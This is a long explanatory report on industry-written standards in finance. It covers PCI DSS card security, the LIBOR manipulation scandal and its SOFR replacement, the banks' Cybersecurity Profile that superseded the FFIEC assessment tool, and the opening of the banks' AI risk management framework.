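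These claims are weaker evidence for the standard than they appear. If 80% of firms are non-compliant at any moment, ten randomly chosen breached firms would all be non-compliant about one time in nine, even if compliance had no effect on security. Investigators also examine a breached firm much more closely than assessors examine other firms. The claims may well be true, but they support the text of the standard only by implying that a certificate is weak evidence of a firm's security a few months later. The council told Congress that an assessment was only a "snapshot in time".

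Some certificates are unreliable on the day they are issued. Rahaman and colleagues built a test shopping site into which they could insert 35 security flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could detect. They then paid six scanning services, charging $250 to $2,995 a year, to certify it. All six certified the site while it still had major flaws, some even after detecting a fault that should have meant automatic failure. The researchers also ran a light check of 1,203 real online shops and found that 86% had at least one disqualifying violation. They did not test the on-site audits that large merchants need, so the results apply mainly to smaller firms.

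PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) recommends payment standards as a model for AI developers because they turn broad questions of trust into testable requirements. PCI DSS does this well, but the scanning experiment suggests that writing such requirements is easier than getting testers to enforce them strictly when the firms they test are also their customers.

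### No study isolates the standard's effect

Compliant firms report fewer breaches. In a 2011 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, 64% of compliant organisations had suffered no card breach in two years, compared with 38% of the others, according to eWeek's *PCI-DSS Compliance Helps Prevent Data Breaches Despite IT Doubts* (2011). But compliant firms may also have larger security budgets and better managers, which could explain the difference. Imperva, which sells security products, took part in the study. Dark Reading reports that 88% of respondents did not agree that compliance had reduced their breaches.

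No study appears to have separated the effect of PCI DSS from such differences between firms. Park and Hastings state that research has shown that the standard reduces fraud, but they cite only a master's thesis on cybersecurity regulation and a book chapter on how to implement the standard.

It would be hard to study whether compliance reduces breaches. The networks imposed the standard by contract throughout the country, which left no similar merchants outside it for comparison. Known breaches are also rare. The survey of merchants' banks counted 119 breached merchants out of 1.14 million in a year, or about one in 9,600. If compliance halved that risk, 10,000 compliant merchants would have, on average, about half a breach fewer per year than 10,000 others.

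Breach notification laws have been easier to study than state laws based on PCI DSS. Every state passed a law between 2003 and 2018 requiring firms to disclose breaches, and the staggered dates let researchers compare states that had such a law with states that did not yet have one. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no systemic evidence that these laws reduced breaches. The result does not transfer to PCI DSS, which covers how firms protect data and not just when they disclose breaches, but it is a reason not to assume that a plausible security rule works.

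### Who pays for fraud

Merchants have long argued that the networks wrote the standard to move their own costs onto others. Hogan (2009), in *Testimony of David Hogan on Behalf of the National Retail Federation*, called it "a tool to shift risk" away from banks and card companies. His main example was the rules for disputed charges, under which a merchant lost the money if it could not find the records of a sale by card number, often long afterwards. The card companies therefore required merchants to keep numbers that many did not want, and then to pay for guarding them. In 2007 the retailers proposed keeping only an authorisation code and a shortened receipt. Hogan told Congress that the card industry had dismissed the idea without addressing its merits.

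Michael Jones, the technology chief of the craft retailer Michaels Stores, told the same U.S. House of Representatives hearing that his company had been asking its bank for three years to accept encrypted card numbers, but the bank would not. PCI DSS did not require encryption on private networks.

Visa replied that security was a shared responsibility. It had offered $20 million in incentives to large merchants that complied, and had campaigned for merchants to stop storing stripe data, security codes and PINs and to keep less card data overall. Visa also said that the banks that issue cards bear most of the loss from fraud, because cardholders owe nothing for charges they did not make. Jones maintained that the retailer pays. Both accounts can be partly right. Hogan explained that shops were guaranteed payment if they followed the card companies' steps, while online merchants bore the whole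 loss on a disputed sale. After a breach, Visa's recovery programme also let issuing banks reclaim some of their losses.

Minnesota's law makes merchants pay if they keep forbidden data, and there is a good case for this, since they could easily remove the danger they create. The retailers' argument is much stronger where the danger comes from the design of the payment system, which only the networks and banks can change. Visa's campaign did not fully address that argument, because merchants could not reasonably delete card numbers they still needed for disputes. But a better design would not have ended fraud. CU Times' *Card Industry Security Standards Draw Heat From Congress* (2009) noted that online fraud often grew quickly in countries that adopted chip-and-PIN cards.

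Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, doubted that the country would have a more secure system while the card industry wrote the standards. The subcommittee holding the hearing warned the card companies to improve PCI DSS or face federal legislation. Congress had not passed such a law when Target was breached more than four years later.

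## LIBOR, a benchmark that banks ran and governments took over

The card networks wrote rules for merchants, but large banks in London influenced other firms more directly, by supplying the figures behind an interest rate used in other people's contracts. That rate, the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), was an estimate of what a large bank would pay to borrow from another bank without collateral. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade association with more than 200 member banks, ran it from the mid-1980s.

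The British government took LIBOR away from the association after a scandal in 2012, and regulators closed it down in stages between 2021 and 2024. In the United States, the Federal Reserve set up a private committee and defined its task. The committee chose LIBOR's replacement in dollar contracts and wrote terms that Congress largely turned into law.

Suppose a company borrowed money at three-month LIBOR plus 2%. Every three months the lender reset the interest rate using the latest published LIBOR, so if LIBOR was 4%, the company paid 6%. This let the lender pass on changes in banks' borrowing costs without renegotiating the loan, and it was fair as long as neither side could influence LIBOR.

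### How the banks set the rate

Each working day, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow a reasonable amount from other banks just before 11 a.m. The banks did this for ten currencies and fifteen loan lengths, from overnight to a year. A bank could submit an estimate even if it had borrowed nothing that day. The data company Thomson Reuters collected the estimates for the BBA, dropped the highest and lowest quarters and averaged the rest. It published the average with each bank's estimate.

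A BBA committee of 15 market practitioners chose the panels, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2008), and only three of the 16 banks on the dollar panel were American. The committee was also responsible for investigating suspicious figures.

Dropping the extremes limits the damage from a false figure but does not eliminate it. In this example with eight banks, the calculation drops the two lowest and two highest figures.

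| | Dropped (lowest) | Averaged | Dropped (highest) | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All banks honest | 4.00, 4.02 | 4.04, 4.06, 4.08, 4.10 | 4.12, 4.14 | 4.07% |
| One bank changes 4.10 to 3.90 | 3.90, 4.00 | 4.02, 4.04, 4.06, 4.08 | 4.12, 4.14 | 4.05% |
| A second changes 4.08 to 3.90 | 3.90, 3.90 | 4.00, 4.02, 4.04, 4.06 | 4.12, 4.14 | 4.03% |

The calculation discards the false 3.90, but that figure takes one of the two lowest places, so an honest 4.02 replaces the honest 4.10 in the average. LIBOR falls by two basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A false figure of 1.00 would have had the same effect. A bank whose honest figure was already one of the two lowest could not have lowered the rate alone. Two banks acting together could lower it by twice as much as one.

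Small changes in LIBOR mattered because so many contracts used it. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), the official inquiry that followed the scandal, put their value at $300 trillion or more. More than half of that was the nominal value of interest rate swaps, not money lent, but one basis point on $300 trillion is still $30 billion a year in interest. Banks with contracts in both directions would gain on some and lose on others.

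### The warnings of 2007 and 2008

When the financial crisis began in August 2007, banks became reluctant to lend to one another, and a high LIBOR submission could suggest that a bank was in trouble. Barclays submitted relatively high figures that month and borrowed twice from the Bank of England's emergency facility. After newspapers questioned its finances, managers told the staff who submitted its figures to keep them close to those of the other banks.

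According to the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which Barclays accepted as accurate, a Barclays manager told the BBA off the record in November 2007 that dollar LIBOR was too low because banks were "afraid to stick their heads above the parapet". The manager named other banks and suggested that the BBA write to the whole panel. Barclays itself kept submitting figures it believed were too low.

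Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), also received warnings. Auditors reviewed about 97,000 documents from 2007 to 2009 for the FSA's *Internal Audit report* (2013). They found 74 sets of communications that referred to low submissions or could be read that way, including 26 that referred to them directly.

The evidence was less clear at the time than it looks now. In May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* compared banks' submissions with the cost of insuring their debt and named five banks whose figures seemed too low. FSA staff found real faults in the analysis, which compared rates for different lengths of time. Banks were also lending so little to each other that honest estimates could have differed from other market rates. But the auditors concluded that the FSA should have considered deliberate under-reporting instead of assuming that market conditions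 explained everything.

### The association's response

The BBA brought forward its annual review of LIBOR in April 2008. A London court later heard that the BBA had considered asking a large number of panel banks to raise their figures together, but dropped the idea for fear that its members would disapprove (reported in the trade publication Risk.net, *Hayes trial hears BBA ditched plan to stop Libor 'low-balling'*). This is unusually direct evidence of a conflict of interest, because the BBA represented the banks whose figures it was supposed to police.

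Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, sent the Bank of England a list of improvements to LIBOR. In *LIBOR recommendations* (Geithner, 2008), he proposed that auditors confirm the accuracy of banks' figures, that more American banks join the dollar panel and that the BBA drop loan lengths with little trading. He also suggested choosing 16 banks at random each day from a larger panel and publishing only the figures that entered the average. Banks would then have less reason to hide a high figure, because a bank whose figure was not published might not have been drawn that day.

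The BBA's first announcement, on 30 May, promised stronger oversight but gave no details. The Governor of the Bank of England called it "wholly inadequate", according to the Bank's *Timeline of Bank/Federal Reserve/BBA communications about BBA Libor Review in 2008*. His officials then worked on the BBA's consultation paper but told the association not to use the Bank's name in it. The Bank explained in *Further information and correspondence in relation to the BBA Libor Review* (2012) that LIBOR was a private, unregulated arrangement, so public authorities should not endorse or decide the outcome. Officials therefore had some influence over the reforms without taking responsibility for them.

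In August the BBA reported that the banks answering its consultation were confident in their own figures. Barclays had answered without mentioning its managers' instructions. MPA's *LIBOR gets enhanced governance and scrutiny procedures* reports that in December the BBA created two new sub-committees and a three-step disciplinary procedure, and opened its main committee to users of LIBOR and to banks outside the panels. The BBA did not remove any bank from a panel as a result of the review. Four years later it still published rates for fifteen loan lengths and every bank's figure each day.

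### What investigators found

The warnings were about banks that wanted to look healthy. Investigators also found that banks had changed their figures to make money on derivatives, a practice not mentioned in any of the documents the FSA's auditors searched.

From 2005, Barclays traders asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's LIBOR figures to raise or lower them. In March 2006, a submitter told a trader that he was "going 90" although "91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90% instead of 4.91%. The trader promised to put the submitter's name in golden letters in a future book about the business, and the submitter asked to be left out.

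Another trader wrote in September 2005 that a quarter of a basis point would cost the bank $154,687.50. A second figure in the same message implies half that loss, but even with the smaller loss, the two-basis-point fall in the example above would have cost about $620,000. The day after the message, Barclays submitted the highest figure on the panel. The calculation would have excluded that figure, but submitting it could still have raised the average.

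Traders also approached other banks. One trader had arranged for four of them to help with EURIBOR, a similar rate for the euro, and wrote afterwards that "the trick is you must not do this alone".

On 27 June 2012 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) fined Barclays £59.5 million, reduced from £85 million because the bank settled early (*Final Notice*, 2012). American authorities fined it another $360 million. The FSA found that Barclays had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009. Other banks paid more to settle with authorities in several countries: UBS about $1.5 billion in 2012, the Royal Bank of Scotland about $612 million in 2013 and Deutsche Bank $2.5 billion in 2015.

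Prosecutors had less lasting success against individuals. In 2022 a US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because the government had failed to prove that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that a figure influenced by trading interests could never be a genuine estimate. The court thought a properly instructed jury could still have convicted him. The BBA's question was hypothetical and had a range of defensible answers, which made it hard to prove that any one answer was false.

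### The British government takes control

Soon after the Barclays fine, the government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior FSA official, to review LIBOR. He reported in September 2012 that the BBA lobbied for the banks it oversaw and that nobody outside the committee knew who sat on it. The FSA could not supervise LIBOR directly, because submitting figures was not a regulated activity.

Wheatley nevertheless wanted a private organisation to run LIBOR, because it would have more reason than a public body to keep the rate useful. He recommended that the BBA hand it over to a new administrator, that the FSA regulate both the administrator and the banks, and that Parliament make manipulation a crime. He also recommended that banks support their estimates with records of actual transactions, and that the BBA stop publishing rates backed by too little trading and wait three months before publishing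 each bank's figures.

The government accepted all of this, and the new law took effect in April 2013. Anyone who deliberately manipulated a benchmark it covered could go to prison for up to seven years, which Parliament raised to ten in 2021. ICE Benchmark Administration, part of an American exchange group, took over LIBOR from the BBA in February 2014. The European Union's Benchmarks Regulation, which mostly applied from January 2018, extended supervision to benchmarks in general and let regulators make banks keep contributing to critical ones for a limited time.

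Wheatley had decided against replacing LIBOR because a quick change could destabilise markets and set off lawsuits over existing contracts. He even rejected moving the daily calculation from 11 a.m. to 2 p.m., when more American banks could have taken part, partly because many contracts named the earlier time. The scandal had not noticeably reduced the use of LIBOR, and a rival rate set in New York had closed that August for lack of business.

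The reforms dealt with the conflict of interest but could not revive lending between banks, so banks still had to estimate most of their figures. They now did so at greater legal risk, and some wanted to leave the panels. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had taken over this part of the FSA's work, said his agency had worked hard to keep them. The remaining banks had agreed to stay until the end of 2021, but he could not guarantee that LIBOR would survive after that.

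Most panels ended on that date, but the main dollar rates continued until 30 June 2023. The FCA then ordered the administrator to publish three dollar rates until September 2024 using a formula instead of banks' estimates, according to PwC's *LIBOR and reference rate reform*.

LIBOR meets a strict test of lock-in. Almost everyone who answered Wheatley's consultation agreed that it was defective, but existing contracts depended on it, so the last panel did not close until nearly eleven years later.

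### A replacement chosen by a private committee

The Federal Reserve, with the Treasury and other agencies, convened the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC) in November 2014. Its members were private firms, at first mainly large derivatives dealers. The Federal Reserve asked them to choose a rate with almost no credit risk, recommend contract terms that would apply if a benchmark ended, and plan the move to the new rate.

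The Alternative Reference Rates Committee compared rates from several markets. It rejected those based on unsecured borrowing for a fixed period, because there were few such loans even in normal times and fewer in a crisis, and the borrowers kept changing. According to its *ARRC Closing Report* (2023), the committee did its own analysis instead of relying on administrators' assurances. LIBOR's new administrator, for example, had certified that LIBOR met international principles for benchmarks.

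In June 2017 the committee unanimously chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US Treasury securities. The New York Fed calculates it from actual trades, often worth more than $1 trillion a day, so a bank cannot move it by submitting an estimate. Most firms treated the choice as a precaution until Bailey's speech a month later.

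Some regional banks objected that in a crisis their borrowing costs might rise while SOFR fell, which would reduce the profit on their loans. Their argument was reasonable, and regulators let banks use other suitable rates for business loans. But rates that include bank credit risk tend to depend on the same thinly traded markets that had undermined LIBOR.

### From contract terms to statute

Choosing a new rate did not change old contracts. Many required the parties to ask several banks for quotes if LIBOR was unavailable, but banks were unlikely to answer. A floating-rate bond would then typically have paid the last published LIBOR until it matured, while many business loans would have switched to a much higher rate. Changing a bond's terms generally required the consent of every holder.

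The committee wrote replacement terms for six kinds of loan and security after consulting lenders, borrowers and others. Derivatives dealers used a separate protocol from their own association. The committee also proposed a law for older contracts that the parties could not amend. New York, whose law governs many financial contracts, passed it in April 2021, and Congress followed with the nationwide LIBOR Act in March 2022.

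Under the act, a contract without a workable replacement switched automatically to a rate based on SOFR. If a contract let someone choose the new rate, the act protected that person from lawsuits for choosing the SOFR-based rate. Contracts that already named a clear alternative kept it.

Congress made one important change. New York's law gave effect to replacements that the private committee recommended, but the federal act left the choice to the Federal Reserve Board, within limits that Congress set. Congress thus avoided what Nevada had done when it let a private council's future decisions alter its card-security law.

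LIBOR was usually higher than SOFR because it included the risk that a bank might fail, so a straight swap would have cost lenders money. For three-month LIBOR, the act adds 0.26161 percentage points to the SOFR-based rate, the median gap over five years. If the SOFR-based rate is 5%, a loan at LIBOR plus 2% now costs 5% + 0.26% + 2%, or 7.26%. The adjustment comes to about $26,000 a year on a $10 million loan. It is fair only on average, so a borrower loses slightly whenever the gap would have been smaller.

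### The two committees compared

| | BBA's LIBOR committee before 2012 | ARRC |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Oversee the association's own rate | Carry out a task set by the Federal Reserve |
| Members | Mainly panel banks, with names not public | Dealers at first, later also insurers, asset managers and trade groups, with names public |
| Officials | Commented from outside | Attended without a vote |
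| Published data | Banks' estimates, without the trades behind them | SOFR comes with daily figures on trading volumes and rates |
| Main conflict of interest | Banks profited from the figures they supplied | Members held contracts affected by the terms they wrote |

The ARRC also published its agendas and minutes (Alternative Reference Rates Committee, 2023). A lender on the committee could still gain from a generous adjustment, but borrowers could see a proposal and object before it took effect. The counterparties of Barclays's traders, by contrast, did not know that anyone was influencing the rate.

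Official backing explains only part of the difference between the two groups. The ARRC had to design a replacement once, whereas the BBA had to police a figure every day while its members stood to gain or lose money from it. The ARRC also had a deadline, and most firms had kept using LIBOR despite official warnings until Bailey set one. The ARRC says the change avoided serious disruption, but that the private sector spent billions of dollars and millions of hours of work on it.

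The ARRC also tried to keep a new rate, term SOFR, from becoming as fragile as LIBOR. SOFR is an overnight rate, so a company that borrows for three months may not know its interest bill until the end. Term SOFR, which the exchange operator CME Group derives from SOFR derivatives, gives the figure in advance. But if too many traders used term SOFR, trading in those derivatives could shrink, weakening the basis for the rate. The ARRC therefore recommended limiting term SOFR mainly to business loans, and CME wrote the limits into its licence. The ARRC called these recommendations permanent and then disbanded in November 2023, leaving the New York Fed to set up a new group to promote them.

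## The banks' cybersecurity profile and the regulators' tool it replaced

American regulators issued their own cybersecurity questionnaire for banks in 2015. They withdrew it on 31 August 2025 and pointed banks to several alternatives, including one written by the industry, the Profile. The Cyber Risk Institute, which maintains the Profile, later wrote the AI framework that the Treasury published. British authorities moved in the opposite direction with LIBOR, which they took away from a bankers' association.

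### Overlapping questions

A large bank in the United States may answer to several federal agencies, state supervisors and foreign authorities. In the 2010s, these regulators asked about many of the same safeguards in different words. The American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2018) published the complaint that regulators had no standard way to discuss cybersecurity or write rules about it. A bank might therefore have to present the same evidence about its passwords in several forms.

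*The CRI Coalition*, an interview published by the securities-processing company DTCC, cites an industry survey in which heads of information security reported spending up to 40% of their time on requests from regulators. That figure is the top of the range, and the people who reported it wanted relief, but the complaint had some substance. Congress's audit office, the GAO, interviewed ten financial firms for *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), and more consistent rules were among the four kinds of help the firms requested most often.

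### The regulators' tool of 2015

Congress created the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) as a forum to make bank examinations more consistent. In June 2015 the FFIEC released the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool after what it described as a pilot at more than 500 institutions.

A bank using the tool first rated its inherent risk, the danger from its technology, products, connections and outside threats before counting any safeguards. It then compared its practices with statements in five areas, each with five levels of maturity from "baseline" to "innovative". For example, one baseline statement was that the bank's software developers followed secure coding practices, and one at the next level was that the bank also tested the security of every application at each stage after design.

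A government paperwork filing, OCC's *FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool* (2015), estimated 17,259 responses and 1,380,720 hours of work, or 80 hours per response.

Banks did not have to use the tool, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, used it when examining them. In *Cybersecurity* (2016), the OCC told banks that its examiners would complete the assessment at every one of them by the end of the 2017 supervisory year. The OCC did not expect banks to reach any particular level of maturity. However, the tool's baseline statements included existing legal requirements and minimum expectations, so a bank that fell short of them could face formal criticism.

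### How the profile works

The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, through which financial firms work with the government to protect the sector, developed the industry's response. Its working group included banks of all sizes, consultants and representatives of several agencies, and spent two years on the text. The council and a group of trade associations launched the profile on 25 October 2018, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC, Financial Trade Associations Unveil New Cybersecurity Profile* (2018). The regulators' tool was one of the profile's sources, as Manatt's *FSSCC Launches Cybersecurity Profile v1.0* notes.

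A firm using the Profile first answers nine questions that place it in one of four impact tiers. CrossCountry Consulting's *Benefits and Uses of the FSSCC Cybersecurity Profile* explains that the tiers reflect how far the effects of a cyber incident at the firm would spread, from national or international markets (Tier 1) to local ones (Tier 4). The firm then responds to the "diagnostic statements" for its tier, which describe what it should be doing. Tier 1 firms had to address all 277 statements in the Profile's first version.

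Each statement belongs to a subcategory of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cybersecurity framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes for organisations in any industry. The profile also links each statement to the financial regulations and guidance it covers. If three agencies ask about authentication, a bank can collect its evidence once, under one statement, and use the links to show each agency where it has answered their question.

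Under statement PR.AA-03.01, for example, a firm sets authentication requirements according to risk, "which may include multi-factor or out-of-band authentication". Out-of-band authentication confirms a request through a separate channel, such as a phone call. Suggested evidence includes the firm's authentication policy and its risk assessments of particular applications. In the statement's number, PR stands for NIST's "Protect" function, AA for its category on identity and access, and 03 for the subcategory. The final 01 identifies the industry's own statement.

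This is a control objective, which specifies what a safeguard must achieve and lets the firm choose how. That flexibility suits firms with very different systems, but a bank could meet this wording with passwords alone if it judged the risk to be low. Most of the suggested evidence also consists of policies and procedures, which do not show whether the safeguard works. The chemical industry's codes had a similar weakness. Other statements in the profile are more demanding. One calls for regular, independent penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the firm's systems. The suggested evidence for it includes the test results and the plans for fixing any faults.

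### Counting the questions

The profile's sponsors promoted it largely as a way to reduce the number of questions banks had to answer. According to slides published by CEMLA (2019), an association of central banks, it reduced more than 2,300 regulatory provisions to nine tiering questions and 277 statements, a cut of about 88%. The arithmetic is right, but no single bank had to answer 2,300 questions, because the provisions came from authorities around the world.

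The industry's press release, on the website of GFMA, a financial trade association, said that a community bank using the profile could answer up to 73% fewer questions than in "another widely used diagnostic", which was almost certainly the regulators' tool, from the FFIEC. Manatt puts the reduction at 49% to 73%, depending on the size of the firm. If the 49% applies to the largest firms, which had 277 statements in the profile, the regulators' tool had roughly 540 items and a community bank would have had about 150 in the profile.

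| | Regulators' tool | Industry profile |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A council of government agencies | An industry council, then the Cyber Risk Institute |
| How it sorts firms | By their exposure to cyber threats | By the wider damage an incident could cause |
| Total items | Roughly 540 | 277 in 2018, 318 now |
| Items for a small bank | Depended on the maturity level it aimed for | About 150 in 2018, 208 now |

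The real saving was probably smaller than 73%, because a low-risk bank had little reason to work through the old tool's higher maturity levels. The profile's statements can also cover several tasks at once. One covers confirming each user's identity, checking what the user may do, limiting each account to one person and recording who did what.

The profile has also grown. The current version has 318 statements, according to the software company ServiceNow. The U.S. Department of the Treasury puts the minimum for a regulated financial firm at 208, although the separate figures in its table add up to 198. If the minimum is 208, a small bank now has about 60% fewer statements to answer than under the old tool, compared with 73% fewer before.

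The two methods could also classify the same firm differently. A small bank with many online services and outside connections might have rated its inherent risk as high under the regulators' tool, and so aimed for higher maturity. The profile could put the same bank in Tier 4, because its failure would do little damage beyond its local market. That placement makes sense for protecting the financial system, but the bank's own customers may need more protection than its tier suggests.

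### The Cyber Risk Institute

In 2020 the Bank Policy Institute, an association of about 40 large banks, created the Cyber Risk Institute as a non-profit subsidiary to maintain the profile. GAO reports that the Cyber Risk Institute had more than 30 members, including financial firms and trade associations. It offers the profile for free.

The Cyber Risk Institute's board comes largely from the firms that use the profile. In 2020 its members included an officer of the American Bankers Association and a DTCC executive, according to ABA Banking Journal (2020). Mitchell (2023), in *Financial sector's Cyber Risk Institute adds security veterans to board of directors*, reports that three more bank security chiefs, from FirstBank, PNC and Morgan Stanley, joined a board already made up of senior security and privacy officials. These people know which questions are useful, but they also have to answer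 them, and their employers save money if the list is short. FINRA has the same conflict of interest, but the SEC must approve most of its rules, while the Cyber Risk Institute can change its profile without any agency's approval.

The industry may also have influenced NIST. In slides that NIST has published, the profile's drafters proposed adding two functions, governance and supply-chain management, to the five in NIST's framework. When NIST later revised the framework, it added a "Govern" function that includes supply-chain risk. The Cyber Risk Institute took part in that revision, but many other organisations did too, so the resemblance doesn't prove that NIST took the idea from the banks.

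### Retirement without an endorsement

In August 2019 the FFIEC encouraged banks to use a standardised method of assessment and listed four examples, including its own tool and the industry profile. The bankers' association, which had helped to write the profile, reported this in the ABA Banking Journal under the headline *FFIEC Statement Supports Industry-Developed Cybersecurity Profile* (2019). The headline was generous, because the profile was only one of the four examples.

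The FFIEC promised in 2015 to update its tool as threats changed. When GAO described the tool in September 2020, it cited a version from May 2017. On 29 August 2024 the FFIEC announced that it would remove the tool from its website a year later instead of revising it to match NIST's new framework. The FFIEC's *CAT Sunset Statement* calls the tool's fundamental controls "sound", but the state supervisors' *FFIEC CAT Sunset Frequently Asked Questions* (CSBS, 2024) describes the tool, used alone, as "an inadequate assessment tool".

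The FFIEC first referred banks to two government resources, NIST's framework and the federal cybersecurity agency's performance goals. It said banks could also consider industry resources, naming the institute's profile and the Center for Internet Security's controls. It also said that it "does not endorse any particular tool", that the tools "are not examination programs" and that examiners might ask about matters the tools did not cover. The credit union regulator kept its own toolbox for credit unions.

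Some software companies have since claimed much more for the profile. Vanta's *Determine your CRI impact tier* calls it "regulator-backed". ServiceNow's *Perform CRI tiering questionnaire to determine the tier value of entity* says that firms that comply with the profile's statements "automatically comply with all the regulations and standards" of the financial sector. The FFIEC's statement supports neither claim, and a small bank that believed them could go into an examination unprepared.

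### How examiners use it

The OCC had stopped relying on the FFIEC's tool before the announcement. In 2023 it introduced its own Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program, a set of examination procedures that follows NIST's framework. It also published a table linking its procedures to the industry profile, the FFIEC's tool and other frameworks. An examiner can use the table to find the part of a bank's self-assessment that is relevant to a given procedure.

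The OCC updated its cybersecurity work programme on 21 September 2026. *The OCC's New Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program*, by Tandem, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the programme still has 89 procedures and that the OCC still links them to the profile. Banks may choose their own method of self-assessment. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) lists the profile as one of several resources for examiners, alongside NIST's framework and government alerts.

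The OCC uses the profile as a reference and has not replaced the public examination with it. The banks the OCC supervises hold 67% of all US bank assets. Other agencies may use the profile differently.

### Less duplication, less public control

The clearest gain for banks is that they can organise their evidence once. Examiners may gain too, if they spend less time working out how a bank's documents relate to their questions. The institute also seems to have adopted NIST's revised framework sooner than the government did. The profile already followed it by August 2026, when the Treasury used the profile for its goals for suppliers, while the OCC did not update its procedures until September.

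The public lost a free questionnaire that government agencies had written and could change. The loss is limited because the law still sets the banks' duties and examiners still choose their own questions. But a bank's self-assessment affects which weaknesses its managers notice between examinations, and the industry now writes one of the main lists they use. If the institute removed a useful statement that went beyond the law, banks might stop checking whether they met it long before an examiner noticed.

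Comparing banks may also have become harder. Merriam (2025) writes in the Richmond Fed article *Say Goodbye to the CAT* that the tool was meant to give banks a repeatable way to measure their preparedness over time. According to Tandem, the OCC told Congress in 2022 that using the tool helped the agency measure preparedness across the federal banking system. The OCC can still compare its own examination results, but banks' self-assessments are harder to compare if one bank uses the profile and another uses NIST's framework.

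The Treasury's goals for suppliers extend the profile's influence beyond banks, because the industry council that led the drafting took them all from the profile's Tier 4. Suppliers that handle sensitive data or support critical operations have 167 goals and other suppliers have 113, compared with 81 in the government's general list for critical infrastructure. Following these goals could raise suppliers' minimum level of safety. But one of the Treasury's stated purposes is to "avoid heavier regulatory alternatives", so a government department is openly presenting an industry text as a way to forestall regulation.

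### No measure of security

About 100 firms had begun to use the profile by 2020, and several told GAO they had built it into their own security frameworks. This shows that firms found the profile useful, but not that it made them safer. GAO also found that the Treasury had no measures of whether the sector's cybersecurity efforts were working. GAO had recommended such measures in 2015, but the Treasury had still not fully adopted them by February 2020, partly because it depended on firms to volunteer the information.

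Banks must now report serious computer-security incidents to their federal regulator within 36 hours of identifying them, so an agency could compare incidents at similar banks that use different tools. It would need to adjust for the banks' security budgets, since well-funded banks may have been the first to adopt the profile. No agency appears to have published such a comparison.

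## AI controls written by US banks

The Cyber Risk Institute's cybersecurity profile covers safeguards that bank examiners have long checked. The institute's second major text, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, contains 230 control objectives for artificial intelligence, on which public authorities had written much less. The framework is dated 9 February 2026, and the Treasury released it ten days later.

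The banks' text covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which can also take actions such as sending a payment. The federal banking agencies left out both when they revised their own guidance on banks' models in April.

### Who took part

The institute worked under the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, which linked the industry council behind the cybersecurity profile with a government committee of federal and state financial regulators. The group brought together senior executives of financial firms, regulators and "other key stakeholders", according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*. William Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, was an executive member.

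More than 100 financial institutions contributed to the framework. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) describes them as ranging from community banks and credit unions to multinational banks, investment firms, insurers and trade associations. Public agencies also contributed, most notably NIST, whose general AI framework supplied the structure. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped write the text and now advertises that experience to banks that want help applying it, so it has a commercial interest in a framework that banks find hard to apply alone.

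KPMG's list includes no consumer group. One may have been among the Treasury's "other key stakeholders", but the Treasury did not name them. Customers bear some of the harm when an AI system wrongly refuses a loan or gives bad advice, while the bank pays for the controls that might have prevented it. The drafters apparently did not consult customers, although one of the objectives, Map 5.2.2, calls for banks to consult stakeholders and make plans to reduce adverse effects, as summarised by Illinois Lawyer Now (2026).

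### What the Treasury did and did not do

The Treasury publicized the framework and gave it a degree of official approval, but no legal force. Its announcement, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, offers banks "practical resources" and sets no deadline, penalty or reporting requirement.

Some advisers have nevertheless made the framework sound like regulation. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) attributes it to the Treasury and announces a "new regulatory sheriff". Taft quotes the framework's website, which more accurately calls it "industry-led".

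Besides safety, the Treasury wanted "quicker and more widespread adoption" of AI in finance, and it presented the wider project as a way to promote American AI systems abroad. Safety and faster adoption can be compatible, since a bank that trusts its controls may use AI sooner. But people writing a framework to speed up adoption have little reason to include an objective that would make banks give up a profitable use.

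The framework was one of six documents that the Treasury planned to release in February. The industry council had released the last four by 26 March, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026). The series also covers identity, fraud, explainability and data practices.

One companion document, the AI Lexicon, defines terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt injection". The law firm ZwillGen points out that the lexicon carries a warning against using it to interpret regulations or private contracts, or treating it as the Treasury's official view. ZwillGen still expects lawyers to cite it as persuasive support. Parties negotiating a contract for an AI system need definitions, and the lexicon's are already published.

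### The four stages

NIST's AI framework applies to any industry and has four functions. Broadly, a firm sets its policies (Govern), finds out where it uses AI and what could go wrong (Map), tests for those problems (Measure) and deals with them (Manage). NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, and the Cyber Risk Institute added its control objectives as a fourth level.

Govern, which covers policies and responsibilities, has the most objectives, with 81 of the 230. Measure has 59, Map 47 and Manage 43. The institute also linked each objective to a risk and to one of NIST's principles for trustworthy AI, such as fairness or privacy.

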